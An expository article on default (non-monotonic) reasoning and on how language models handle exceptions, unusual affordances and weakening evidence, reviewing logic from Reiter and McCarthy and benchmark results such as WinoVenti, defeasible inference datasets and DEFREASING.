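# Common-sense reasoning in language models when the situation changes

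## What does it mean for a common-sense inference to depend on context?

Common-sense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions from incomplete information. Someone who sees an apple in a bowl assumes it is edible, and someone who needs bread on a Tuesday morning assumes the bakery is open. People drop these conclusions when they learn that the apple is rotten or that the day is a public holiday. Since the 1970s, logicians have tried to describe this pattern precisely. Researchers now also study whether language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow it.

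A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, that assigns probabilities to words. To train it, a program hides a word in a text, has the network compute a probability for every candidate, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the hidden word more probable. In most current models, the hidden word is the next one in the text. In a masked language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), it can be anywhere in the sentence. The program repeats this step over billions or trillions of words. Developers usually then train the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, and a reasoning model also learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

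The network can reduce its errors only by learning regularities in the text, such as that "apple" often appears near "eat", that Paris goes with France, and that people walk to nearby places. The philosophers Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe trained models as capturing the statistical distributions of language. Text also mentions rotten apples, so training doesn't prevent a model from learning about exceptions. But ordinary cases appear far more often, and many conditions are so obvious that people rarely write them down. The discussion of errors in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, suggests that models have seen so many examples of people walking to nearby places that they answer "walk" even when the person has to bring a bulky object. This is an interpretation of test scores, since the study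 did not include a count of examples in the training data.

### Defaults, exceptions and generics

A default is a conclusion that is reasonable as long as nothing in the situation counts against it. An exception is a case in which the default conclusion is false, such as the rotten apple. The step from "this is an apple" to "this is edible" is a defeasible inference: it is reasonable on the present information but may have to be withdrawn when more arrives. *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about a particular event rather than a kind of thing. Wet streets suggest that it has rained. Someone who then remembers that the city cleans the streets today, and notices that the rooftops are dry, withdraws the conclusion in light of this information, even though the streets are as wet as before.

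New information can make a conclusion less likely without ruling it out. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a drinking glass that fell. From this premise, most people infer the hypothesis that the glass broke, but they find it much less likely when they learn that the glass fell onto a pile of laundry. Rudinger and colleagues call a hypothesis defeasible if some update, consistent with the premise, would lead a person to find it less likely. They call such an update a weakener, and one that makes the hypothesis more likely a strengthener. Their definition relies on human judgement, which suits everyday matters better than proof does, but people may disagree about individual items.

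People often express defaults as generics. A generic is a generalisation without a quantifier ("all", "most", "some") that tolerates exceptions, such as "birds fly". It is hard to say how many exceptions a generic tolerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "ducks lay eggs" is true, although only mature females lay them. It also notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true of about one tick in a hundred, but reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of more than nine people in ten. So a generic does not mean "most". Some true generics also don't support a default about an individual. One may conclude from "birds fly" that a particular bird flies, but it would be rash to conclude from "ticks carry Lyme disease" that a particular tick is infected. A model that has learned only that "tick" and "Lyme" go together has not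 yet learned whether to draw that conclusion about the tick.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken distinguish pure default reasoning, in which the premises contain everything the reasoner needs, from common-sense reasoning, which also draws on knowledge of the world. For example, someone who hears that John put his hand in a fire uses such knowledge to infer that the hand is hurt. If a model fails a test whose premises already contain the relevant generic and the exception, a lack of world knowledge cannot explain the failure.

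### Monotonicity, and a rule that breaks it

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, has no room for withdrawal. It is monotonic: if a set of premises A supports a conclusion C, then A together with any further premises B also supports C. In symbols, with ⊢ for "supports":

If A ⊢ C, then A ∪ B ⊢ C.

*Circumscription*, a 1980 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, explains why a proof still works when premises are added. Each sentence in a proof is a premise or an axiom, or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and adding premises doesn't change that.

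Everyday inference is non-monotonic, which means that adding premises can undo a conclusion. In the standard example, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support, in the everyday sense, the conclusion that Tweety flies. If we add "Tweety is a penguin" and "penguins are birds that do not fly", the premises together support the opposite conclusion.

*On Reasoning by Default*, a 1978 survey by Raymond Reiter, considers two natural ways to repair this by stating the premises more carefully, and both fail. If "birds fly" means that all birds fly, the premises contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin, and in classical logic contradictory premises support any conclusion. If the rule instead lists its exceptions (every bird flies unless it is a penguin, an ostrich, a fledgling, and so on), the premises are consistent, but they no longer imply that Tweety flies. One would first have to prove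 that Tweety is none of these exceptions, and "Tweety is a bird" doesn't prove that.

Reiter's solution was a new kind of inference rule. In the notation that Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, uses for it, the rule for birds is:

bird(X) : flies(X) / flies(X)

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the stroke is the justification, and the part after the stroke is the conclusion. If X is a bird, and it is consistent with everything else one believes that X flies, then one concludes that X flies. The justification and the conclusion are the same sentence in this example, but the reasoner can use the rule without first proving the justification, as long as nothing disproves it. Antoniou gives the example of German football organisers, who plan on the rule that a game takes place unless there is snow in the stadium. If they first had to establish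 that there would be no snow, they could never schedule a game in winter.

Suppose the reasoner starts with two facts:

bird(Tweety)

penguin(X) → bird(X) ∧ ¬flies(X)

The second line is a strict rule, which has no exceptions: every penguin is a bird and does not fly. The prerequisite bird(Tweety) holds. No fact identifies Tweety as a penguin, so ¬flies(Tweety), "Tweety does not fly", cannot be derived. The justification is therefore consistent, and the reasoner concludes flies(Tweety). Now suppose a third fact is added, penguin(Tweety). The strict rule then yields ¬flies(Tweety), which contradicts the justification, so the default rule no longer applies. The conclusion flies(Tweety) loses its only support, and the reasoner concludes ¬flies(Tweety) instead. If the third fact had been that Tweety is white, the justification would have stayed consistent and the reasoner would still have concluded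 flies(Tweety). The default rule also applies to each individual separately, so the reasoner still concludes that a second bird, Sam, flies, whatever it learns about Tweety.

Matters become harder if "penguins do not fly" is itself only a default:

penguin(X) : ¬flies(X) / ¬flies(X)

Two default rules apply to Tweety the penguin. Birds typically fly, and penguins typically do not. Whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other, and Reiter's original system does not rank them. Later logicians added the specificity principle, which favors the rule about the narrower class, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety does not fly. This principle does not settle cases where neither class is narrower. For example, Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A cautious reasoner does not conclude either that Nixon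 was a pacifist or that he wasn't.

Logicians call the opposite mistake the drowning problem. Some formal systems can't infer that a penguin has wings, because it is an exception to the rule that birds fly. Good default reasoning gives up only the conclusions that the exception affects.

### The qualification problem and the frame problem

In the bird example, one stated fact, that Tweety is a penguin, settles the question. Everyday actions depend on many more conditions. In McCarthy's example of crossing a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another. The qualification problem is that no list of preconditions for an everyday action is ever complete. The problem also applies to birds, which Marvin Minsky, another founder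 of artificial intelligence, raised in a 1982 address. McCarthy's draft *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) answers that address, and its exceptions include penguins, ostriches, dead birds, birds with casts on their wings, and others that nobody has thought of yet.

McCarthy proposed assuming that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He called this circumscription. He illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking to a bridge upstream. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and when shown the solution, he objects that the boat might leak. The puzzle doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, but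 people who know how puzzles work never consider them. If the puzzle did mention a bridge and a leak, they would abandon the usual solution. McCarthy added that the assumption is safe only in puzzles, and someone at a real river should treat it as a guess.

Some of McCarthy's contemporaries thought probabilities would be enough, since a bridge is merely unlikely. He replied that people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they usually have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A language model does compute probabilities, but of words, and it doesn't need a list of what might be wrong with the boat to do so.

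The frame problem, which is easy to confuse with the qualification problem, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Given one rule for the effect of painting and one for the effect of moving, classical logic cannot show that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes an object's colour. One could add a separate statement for each property that each action does not affect, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N statements. The usual remedy is again a default assumption, in this case that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. The river puzzle contains both problems. Assuming that the boat has oars is part of the qualification problem,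 since no one can row without them, and assuming that rowing does not change the number of missionaries is part of the frame problem.

Logicians regard the technical frame problem as more or less solved. Philosophers drew from it a wider question that remains open, which is how a reasoner finds the few relevant facts among everything it knows. The qualification problem raises the same difficulty in practice. For example, everyone knows that a rowboat needs oars, but the hard part is thinking of this only when the oars are missing.

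### Four ways to change the situation

Experiments on language models change the ordinary situation in four main ways. The simplest is to state an exception in the text, a fact that makes the default assumption false, such as that the apple is rotten. The model then has to give that fact priority over what is usually true of apples.

An object's affordance is what it allows someone to do with it in given circumstances, and an unusual use changes that affordance. McCarthy observed that people readily assume a tool will serve its intended purpose unless something prevents it. Circumstances can also make an unintended use sensible. For example, someone without a screwdriver can turn a slotted screw with the edge of a coin. The text may describe the circumstances fully and still leave the model to work out what they permit.

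A hidden constraint is a decisive condition that the text leaves out. The best-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there to be washed. This is an instance of the qualification problem, because the model must supply a precondition that the question doesn't mention.

An altered familiar problem is a well-known puzzle with an edit that changes the answer, such as the river crossing with a bridge. The edit is as explicit as a stated exception, but it competes with the original puzzle and its solution, which may have appeared many times in the training text. A model can therefore give a complete and fluent answer to the original puzzle instead of the edited one.

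### Why a test needs both cases

Suppose a test consists of a hundred questions about rotten apples, and a model answers "inedible" every time. It scores 100 per cent, but so would a model that calls every apple, or every object, inedible. Adding a hundred questions about sound apples would expose such a model, since it would get all of them wrong. Questions about sound apples would not be enough on their own, because a model that calls everything edible would get them all right.

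In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this point into a measure for choices between two actions. A model's selectivity is the rate at which it chooses the constrained action when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it chooses that action when the constraint does not apply. By the same calculation, a model that calls all the apples inedible, whether rotten or sound, scores zero, while one that distinguished them perfectly would score 100. The measure shows whether the answer changes with the relevant fact, but not how the model reached that answer internally.

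The two cases must also be alike in everything else. If the questions about rotten apples were longer, or worded more gloomily, a model could respond to the length or the tone. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are two test items that differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer. One of Li and colleagues' pairs replaces "couch" with "lamp", so that the object is no longer too heavy to carry. They allowed the two versions to differ in length by at most two words. They also had five people judge each version, and kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the action. They discarded scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable after the edit, because either answer would then be correct.

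## Do models know that a rotten apple is not edible?

The rotten apple example comes from Do and Pavlick (2021), *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, which tests masked language models. BERT readily associates "apple" with "edible", but this could reflect either common sense or just how often the two words occur together. The two explanations predict different answers only when the apple is rotten. Do and Pavlick therefore built a large set of minimal pairs in which the usual word is correct in one version and the exception is correct in the other.

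Earlier papers had already given reason to suspect that models rely on mere association. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) found that BERT gave the false word a higher probability than the true one in every simple negated sentence tested, such as "A robin is not a …", although it did much better on negated sentences that people might naturally write. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT's top word for "Birds cannot …" was "fly", the same as for "Birds can …".

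### How WinoVenti works

Do and Pavlick used this weakness to find which words BERT associates with a noun regardless of the rest of the sentence. Their procedure, WinoVenti, has five steps.

1. **Find the associations.** BERT-large, the larger of the two standard versions, fills the blank in "The apple is …" and in "The apple is not …". Any word near the top of both lists, such as "edible", counts as an association. Do and Pavlick drew their nouns from a list of 1,854 object concepts.

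2. **Collect exceptions.** Crowd workers see "The apple is edible" and supply up to three adjectives for an apple that is not, such as "inedible" or "plastic". They also flag statements that make no sense. This step produced 2,994 exceptions.

3. **Keep those the model disfavours.** A pair of words stays in only if BERT-large gives the associated word a higher probability than the exception in the bare sentence "The apple is …". If BERT-large had ranked "inedible" above "edible", the pair would have dropped out. The filter left 2,745 combinations of a noun and two words.

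4. **Collect premises.** Workers write two opening sentences that differ by one word, so that each makes a different answer more likely. For the apple, the two versions are "Zeke says that the apple is delicious" and "Zeke says that the apple is rotten". Both continue with "The apple is …".

5. **Validate.** Three workers judge each pair. They reject it if both answers could be right, as with a popsicle made out of vitamins, which is edible and nutritious. They also reject it if the changed word is a synonym of the answer, as when a "loaded" test tube is "filled". The final set has 2,176 pairs about 978 different things.

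The associations in the first step come from BERT-large, and not all of them are reasonable defaults. Do and Pavlick got sensible results, such as sweet honey and comfortable couches, when they looked only at the top prediction, but the top eight predictions for a compass included "accurate", "true", "right" and "wrong". The later steps removed many odd cases, but the test still measures departures from what BERT-large tends to predict, which is often but not always what people would assume.

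A model answers a prompt correctly if it gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. For a rotten apple, it only has to rank "inedible" above "edible", even if it gives some other word a higher probability than either.

### The results

BERT-large chose the right word in 89.8% of the ordinary prompts and 18.4% of the exception prompts. People scored 91.1% and 90.2%. All twelve models that Do and Pavlick tested showed the same steep drop. Most were variants of BERT that differ in size or training.

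The table gives their scores for five of the models, in per cent. The last column gives their selectivity in choosing the exception word.

| | Ordinary prompts | Exception prompts | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.0 | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| BERT-large | 89.8 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.3 | 29.2 | 10.5 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 80.7 | 31.9 | 12.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 77.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 |
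| People | 91.1 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

Changing "delicious" to "rotten" raised BERT-large's rate of choosing the exception word by about 8 percentage points and people's rate by 81. The increase was less than 13 points for all twelve models.

Do and Pavlick compare the exception scores with the 50% that guessing would give. That comparison is too harsh for BERT-large, because the third step kept only pairs in which BERT-large favoured the associated word. If the premise had no effect, BERT-large would score 100% on ordinary prompts and 0% on exceptions. Its actual scores show that the premise had a small effect.

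### Did the filter produce the result?

One objection to the whole test is that Do and Pavlick selected the items against BERT-large, so a low score on exceptions was partly built in. Most of the selection happened in the first step, which used the words to which BERT-large already gave the highest probability. The filter itself removed only about one combination in twelve.

If selection against BERT-large fully explained the low scores on the exceptions, models with very different associations should have done well on them. The other eleven models do have different associations, yet they scored between 19.4% and 32.4%. Do and Pavlick measured the overlap between two models as the number of associations they share, divided by the number that either of them has. The overlap with BERT-large ranged from 0.42 to 0.65 for the single top prediction and never exceeded 0.17 for the top five. ALBERT-xxlarge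 was especially unusual, with the word "adjustable" making up 41% of its associations.

Do and Pavlick also filtered the pairs again for each model. The filter for RoBERTa-large kept 994 of the 2,176 pairs, and the model got 18.9% of the exceptions right on those. Its overall score implies that it got about 38% right on the pairs the filter removed. Selection makes the failure look considerably worse than it is, but RoBERTa-large still did worse than chance on pairs that weren't selected to be hard for it.

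A model might favour "edible" over "inedible" after reading "rotten" even if it has no strong association between apples and "edible". Do and Pavlick found that models outside the BERT family often gave both words very low probabilities, so that small differences decided the answer. One possible source of these differences is that "edible" is a more common word than "inedible" in general. BERT-large's errors also suggest that it favours certain words regardless of context. Among the 20 exception prompts where it favoured the wrong word most strongly, that word was "empty" in 13, compared with only one of the 20 where it did best. Some of these failures may therefore have little to do with what the model has learned about bags or desks.

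### Training on exceptions

The models' training data may have contained too few exceptions. To test this, Do and Pavlick fine-tuned six of the smaller models, training them further on a small set of examples from WinoVenti itself.

In one experiment, the training set contained only exception prompts. Accuracy on unseen exceptions rose quickly while accuracy on ordinary prompts fell. The likely reason is that the right answer in every training example was the less usual word, so a model could reduce its errors by learning to choose the less usual word regardless of the premise. Learning what "rotten" implies should not have made it start calling delicious apples inedible.

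In the other experiment, half of the training examples were ordinary prompts and half were exceptions. Neither habit works on this mixture, so the model has to use the premise. The models improved only slightly on exceptions and still did far better on ordinary prompts. Do and Pavlick concluded that the associations in these models are shallow, and that fixing this may require a different architecture or training objective.

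The training set had only 2,176 prompts, however, and the model has to learn something different from each. "Rotten" bears on whether an apple is edible, and "shivered" on whether a pan is hot. A single word with a constant effect is easier to learn. When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned BERT to tell true sentences from false ones in a small artificial language, it learned the effect of "not" and classified every unseen sentence correctly. The poor result on mixed training may therefore reflect the amount of training as much as the kind of model.

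### When the house is inside the light bulb

*Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) avoids the problem of selection because its test items were chosen without using any model's answers. The researchers wrote 139 sentence templates with verb phrases that imply a size relation, and a program filled in nouns to produce 1,112 sentences. For each sentence, the model must identify which of two objects is bigger in the situation described. "A key box contains a key" fits the usual sizes of things, but "A key box contains a monitor" contradicts them, since the box must then be larger than the monitor.

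OpenAI's GPT-3, the strongest model in the study on ordinary sentences, got 85.6% of those right but only 41.5% of the sentences in which the usual sizes no longer held. People got 81.4% and 79.8% right, respectively. The human scores suggest that some of the generated sentences were unclear, but they don't suggest that the unusual ones were much harder to follow.

Models with more knowledge of ordinary sizes tended to lose more accuracy when a sentence overturned the usual answer, seemingly because of that knowledge. BERT compared sizes at chance without context and stayed near 50% on both kinds of sentence. ALBERT-xxlarge got 70.1% right without context but only 34.6% on the sentences that overturned the usual answer.

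GPT-3's score also depended on how the strange sentence was worded. It scored 56.7% when the sentence contained "in" or "into", as in "He found a monitor in a key box", but 29.6% when the size relation depended on a verb such as "contains" or "fills". Without any context, GPT-3 gave the usual answer 76.4% of the time, so it would have scored about 24% if the strange sentence had made no difference. The prepositions therefore affected its answers much more than the verbs, which had little effect. GPT-3 could evidently use context to override the usual size relation, but it did so reliably only with some wordings, and even then it scored well below people.

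These sentences describe a less familiar situation than the rotten apple does. Apples do rot, and a model may have read about it many times. Hardly anyone writes about monitors in key boxes, and a reader who met one outside a test might suspect a mistake. A wrong answer about the key box could therefore mean that the model did not accept the premise, but that would not explain a wrong answer about the apple.

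### Comparing contexts instead of words

WinoVenti and the size test both measure which of two answers a model favours in a given context. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (2024) describes a framework for testing knowledge of basic concepts that reverses this comparison. The model has to match a piece of text with the context that makes it plausible, rather than with one that makes it implausible.

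The apple shows why this matters. Suppose that a model assigns the following probabilities to the next word (the numbers are invented):

| | "edible" | "inedible" |
|---|---|---|
| After "the apple is delicious" | 10% | 0.1% |
| After "the apple is rotten" | 4% | 1% |

WinoVenti compares the probabilities of the two words within a row. After "rotten", "edible" is still more probable than "inedible", so the model fails the exception prompt. A test that compares contexts would use the probabilities within each column instead. "Edible" is more probable after "delicious" than after "rotten", and the reverse is true for "inedible", so the model matches both words to the correct context. The model has learned that "rotten" makes "inedible" more likely, but this knowledge is too weak to outweigh the usual answer.

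Comparing down the column also removes the advantage of common words, because the probability of "edible" is compared only with that of the same word in other prompts. It is a better test of whether a model has the relevant knowledge. Comparing along the row is closer to what matters in use, since someone who asks about a rotten apple needs the right answer and is not helped by a slightly lower probability of the wrong one.

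### Newer models

No one appears to have published WinoVenti results for models from 2024 to 2026. The existing scores are for BERT and its relatives, so they are a poor guide to current chat assistants, which are far larger and have had much more training. The closest evidence on these assistants comes from tests of related abilities.

In *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) study what happens to a thing's properties when a phrase combines two concepts. A property can carry over (an apple on a toothpick is still red), be new (the apple on the toothpick is unstable), or be cancelled (a rotten apple is no longer crisp). Their dataset has 12,315 examples, including 1,613 cancelled properties. They tested six models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

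The main weakness they report concerns new properties, which a combination has but neither of its parts does. When asked for a phrase with a given new property, even o1 often named a combination in which one part already had it. For an apple that is rare, a good answer is "a blue apple", since neither apples nor blue things are generally rare. This task is harder and more creative than choosing between "edible" and "inedible", so o1's difficulty with it does not suggest that o1 would fail on the rotten apple.

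Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested negation more directly in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They inserted a negation into questions from six existing tests, changing "What is the capital of Spain?" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". They then counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly changed its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, the models repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid", much as BERT had repeated "fly".

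Models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside four smaller open models, where the word "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the original answer has strong support, the weakening is not enough and the model still answers "Madrid". As in WinoVenti, the context shifts the model towards a correct answer, but sometimes not enough to override the familiar one.

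Still, people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and almost any other city would be a correct answer. A model may treat the "not" as a mistake, as a helpful person might. Ettinger's results give this idea some support. BERT-large favoured the true word in all of her natural negated sentences, such as one saying that smokers find quitting isn't very easy, and in none of the less natural ones. But she used only a few sentences of each kind, and she suspected that the natural ones were easier mainly because similar statements are more common in the training text.

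Models do much better on rule-based problems. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow a particular interpretation of "not", since different interpretations can lead to different conclusions about the same scenario. For example, one interpretation might treat a statement as false if nothing supports it, while another might leave it undecided. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly, and their written reasoning indicated that they had applied the interpretation properly. The items were artificial, so there was no well-known answer like "Madrid" to repeat. Claude Sonnet 5's errors on the negated questions are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to understand "not".

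## Can models tell whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion?

The tests about rotten apples and oversized monitors check whether a model can identify what is true of a thing in an unusual situation. In other tests, the model receives a conclusion and some new information, and judges whether the information makes the conclusion more or less likely.

A model can change its answers too little or too much in response to new information. After reading that Tweety is a penguin, it may wrongly keep the conclusion that Tweety flies, or wrongly drop the generalisation that birds fly. One overall score can't show which of these errors a model tends to make.

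### Farmers or hikers?

Rudinger and colleagues, who gave the example of the falling glass, also built a dataset of strengtheners and weakeners in 2020. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an update. In one item, the premise is "Two men and a dog are standing among rolling green hills", which leaves open the hypothesis that the men are farmers. An update saying that they are holding pitchforks makes this more likely, so it is a strengthener. An update saying that they are studying a tour map is a weakener, because it suggests they are hikers. Neither update settles whether the men are farmers, since a farmer on holiday might also study a tour map.

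The premises and hypotheses came from three existing datasets:

- **SNLI** pairs image captions with statements. Rudinger and colleagues mostly used statements that the caption neither implies nor contradicts, as with the farmers.
- **ATOMIC** links everyday events to their likely causes and effects. For example, someone throws a pool party because they want to spend time with friends. A weakener is that the party was a family reunion.
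- **Social-Chem-101** contains social norms, such as that you should help your family with funeral expenses. These items have no premise. A weakener is that you can't afford to help.

Crowd workers wrote about 231,000 updates. The rules did not allow an update to contradict the premise or simply negate the hypothesis, so updates meant to weaken the hypothesis had to do so indirectly.

In the classification task, a model labels each update as a strengthener or a weakener. Rudinger and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of RoBERTa for this, and it came close to human accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 50.

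| | RoBERTa, whole item | RoBERTa, update only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 81.6 | 65.1 | 83.6 |
| ATOMIC | 78.3 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| Social-Chem-101 | 86.2 | 71.6 | 87.6 |

The middle column shows a weakness of the test. A model that saw only the update, without the claim it was meant to strengthen or weaken, still did much better than chance. People evidently tend to write different sentences when they try to undermine a claim than when they try to support one, and RoBERTa could learn the difference.

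Rudinger and colleagues therefore emphasize a generation task, in which the model must write an update of the requested type. Human judges accepted between 62% and 68% of the updates by GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, compared with 78% to 87% of those by people. Weakeners were harder to write than strengtheners. The models could write something relevant to the hypothesis, but often not something that had the requested effect. When one model had to weaken the claim that an old man was working in his home workshop, it wrote that he was in his garage, which supports the claim. The GPT-2 models also gave the same sentence as both strengthener and weakener for between a third and a half of the inputs, and another model, BART, did so for more than 96%.

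These scores are now out of date. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 92.6% of the SNLI updates correctly, well above the human score of 83.6%. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o judges everyday evidence better than people do, because the correct label is whichever one the update's writer intended, and some updates may not have the intended effect.

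Srikanth and Rudinger also tested whether the models got the right label for the right reason. They split each hypothesis into its component facts and asked the models how the update affected each one. For example, an update about a city uniform makes it more likely that a man sweeping the pavement is a garbage man, but has no bearing on whether there is a can. GPT-4o was right about 77.2% of the components. Part of the drop is due to the answer "no effect", which the original task didn't offer. When GPT-4o misjudged the component that the update most affected, it still labelled the whole item correctly 75.5% of the time.

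The latest results on these items come from *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), which asked models for the probability of each hypothesis with and without the update. All 15 model set-ups moved the probability in the right direction on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by an average of 25.9 points after a strengthener and lowered it by 24.7 after a weakener. It moved the probability the right way on 83% of the updates, moved it the wrong way on 9%, and left it unchanged on the rest. Some of the wrong moves may be due to faulty labels. When Jhang judged 20 updates without seeing the labels, he disagreed with one label and thought that two other updates had no effect.

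Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its probability estimates less in response to weakeners (18.6 points) than to strengtheners (25.4 points). It might tend to hold on to conclusions, but nobody has established how far the estimates should move. Wording also affected the size of the change. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its estimate by only 16.5 points when "Someone said that" introduced the weakener, which is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence.

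Current models can thus usually tell whether a piece of everyday evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion, but they don't always act on it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found that several models in multi-turn conversations correctly identified evidence that weakened a conclusion and still kept the conclusion.

### Do Wumoxes sleep in trees?

The 2020 dataset has no irrelevant updates, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise when a conclusion should stay as it is. Allaway and McKeown (2025) included such updates in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*. They generated about 95,000 questions from 8,726 generics about animals. Each question concerns whether a type of animal inherits a property from the broader kind it belongs to.

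In one set of questions, the model reads that cats sleep in trees and that a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat. By default, Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then reads one more piece of information and says whether this conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected. The questions follow five patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another type of cat has the property | Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | More likely |
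| A different animal has the property | Koalas are not cats, but they sleep in trees | More likely |
| Another type of cat lacks the property | Cheetahs are cats, but they do not sleep in trees | Less likely |
| A different animal lacks the property | Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | No impact |
| Cats have some other property | Cats sleep in beds | No impact |

The answer for koalas relies on a psychological finding that people consider an argument stronger when its evidence is more diverse. In a stronger version of the cheetah pattern, the Wumox is itself a cheetah. The specificity principle then applies, and a model should drop the conclusion entirely.

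Allaway and McKeown tested twelve models, and none did well on every pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of them. GPT-4o answered a smaller set of questions than the others.

| | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Mistral | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards do | 99.9 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 0.8 |
| Koalas do | 93.6 | 25.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Cheetahs don't | 94.2 | 50.9 | 27.6 | 98.6 |
| Cheetahs don't, and the Wumox is one | 100.0 | 68.9 | 49.3 | 99.4 |
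| Dogs don't | 0.0 | 66.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Cats sleep in beds | 2.1 | 50.0 | 79.4 | 94.3 |

Seven of the twelve models scored at least 95% when the Wumox was a cheetah, so models did not often keep a conclusion they should have dropped in this simple case. Mistral, however, made this mistake about half the time.

Llama 3 had the best overall result, an F1 score of 0.64, which averages performance over the three possible answers. Its accuracy was 89% even though it got almost all the questions with irrelevant information wrong, because there were only a few of them. A model could get nearly the same scores with a crude rule, answering "less likely" if the new sentence denies a property and "more likely" if it affirms one. This rule gives the right answer for leopards, koalas and cheetahs and the wrong one for dogs and beds. Allaway and McKeown found that most models answered "less likely"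 more often when the additional information contained "not", though the results don't prove that Llama 3 followed such a rule.

GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It answered "no impact" to about 60% of the questions and almost never classified a supporting example as strengthening the conclusion. It may have treated a generic such as "cats sleep in trees" as true of all cats until an exception appeared, in which case an example about leopards would add no support.

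Some of these answers are not clearly wrong. When people answered 390 of the questions, they agreed with the official answers 79% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned the koala pattern and the cheetah questions that named real animals. People doubted, for instance, that weasels are relevant to whether hawks eat rabbits. They also disagreed about exceptions such as "moose that have lost their teeth", which one can dismiss as a special case with no bearing on other moose. Outside the koala pattern and those cheetah questions, agreement was 96%. GPT-4o's score of zero on koalas is therefore weak evidence of a failure, but its score on leopards is stronger evidence.

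GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, may have dismissed special cases in the same way. When the Wumox was not itself the exception, GPT-4 scored 34 points lower if the exception was a real type of animal than if it had an invented name, which gives no hint that the case is special. For most models, though, replacing real animals with invented ones made little difference, so gaps in their knowledge of animals can't explain most of the errors.

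### Do birds still fly after the penguin?

The Wumox questions treat the generic as true and test the conclusion. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) asked about the generic itself. Their prompt starts with the question of whether "Birds fly" is true and the answer "yes", then mentions that penguins don't fly and repeats the question. The answer should still be "yes", because a generic can be true despite exceptions.

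One study tested seven medium-sized open models on about 650 everyday generics, keeping only those that each model had initially accepted. A second set consisted of abstract generics such as "Birds have property P", with exceptions such as "Eagles do not have property P". On both sets, every model's agreement fell significantly after an exception was given. Llama 2, Mixtral, Starling and WizardLM then rejected every abstract generic.

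The results suggest that the models do not match human non-monotonic reasoning, although the paper's abstract describes their behavior as consistent with it. People still accept that birds fly after hearing that penguins don't. A reasoner who rejects the statement because of one exception is treating it as "all birds fly", a universal claim that a single exception refutes in classical logic. The result for abstract generics is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, however, because we have many reasons to believe that birds fly but only someone's word that birds have property P. If eagles turn out not to have P, doubting the whole claim is not absurd.

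The results from the control conditions are more troubling, because agreement also fell when the inserted sentence confirmed the generic, as "Owls fly" does. On the abstract set, Mixtral's agreement dropped below 10% after a confirming example. After an unrelated sentence, such as one about using hoes to cut grass, agreement fell below 50% for four models on the everyday generics and below 20% for five on the abstract ones. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets after an unrelated sentence.

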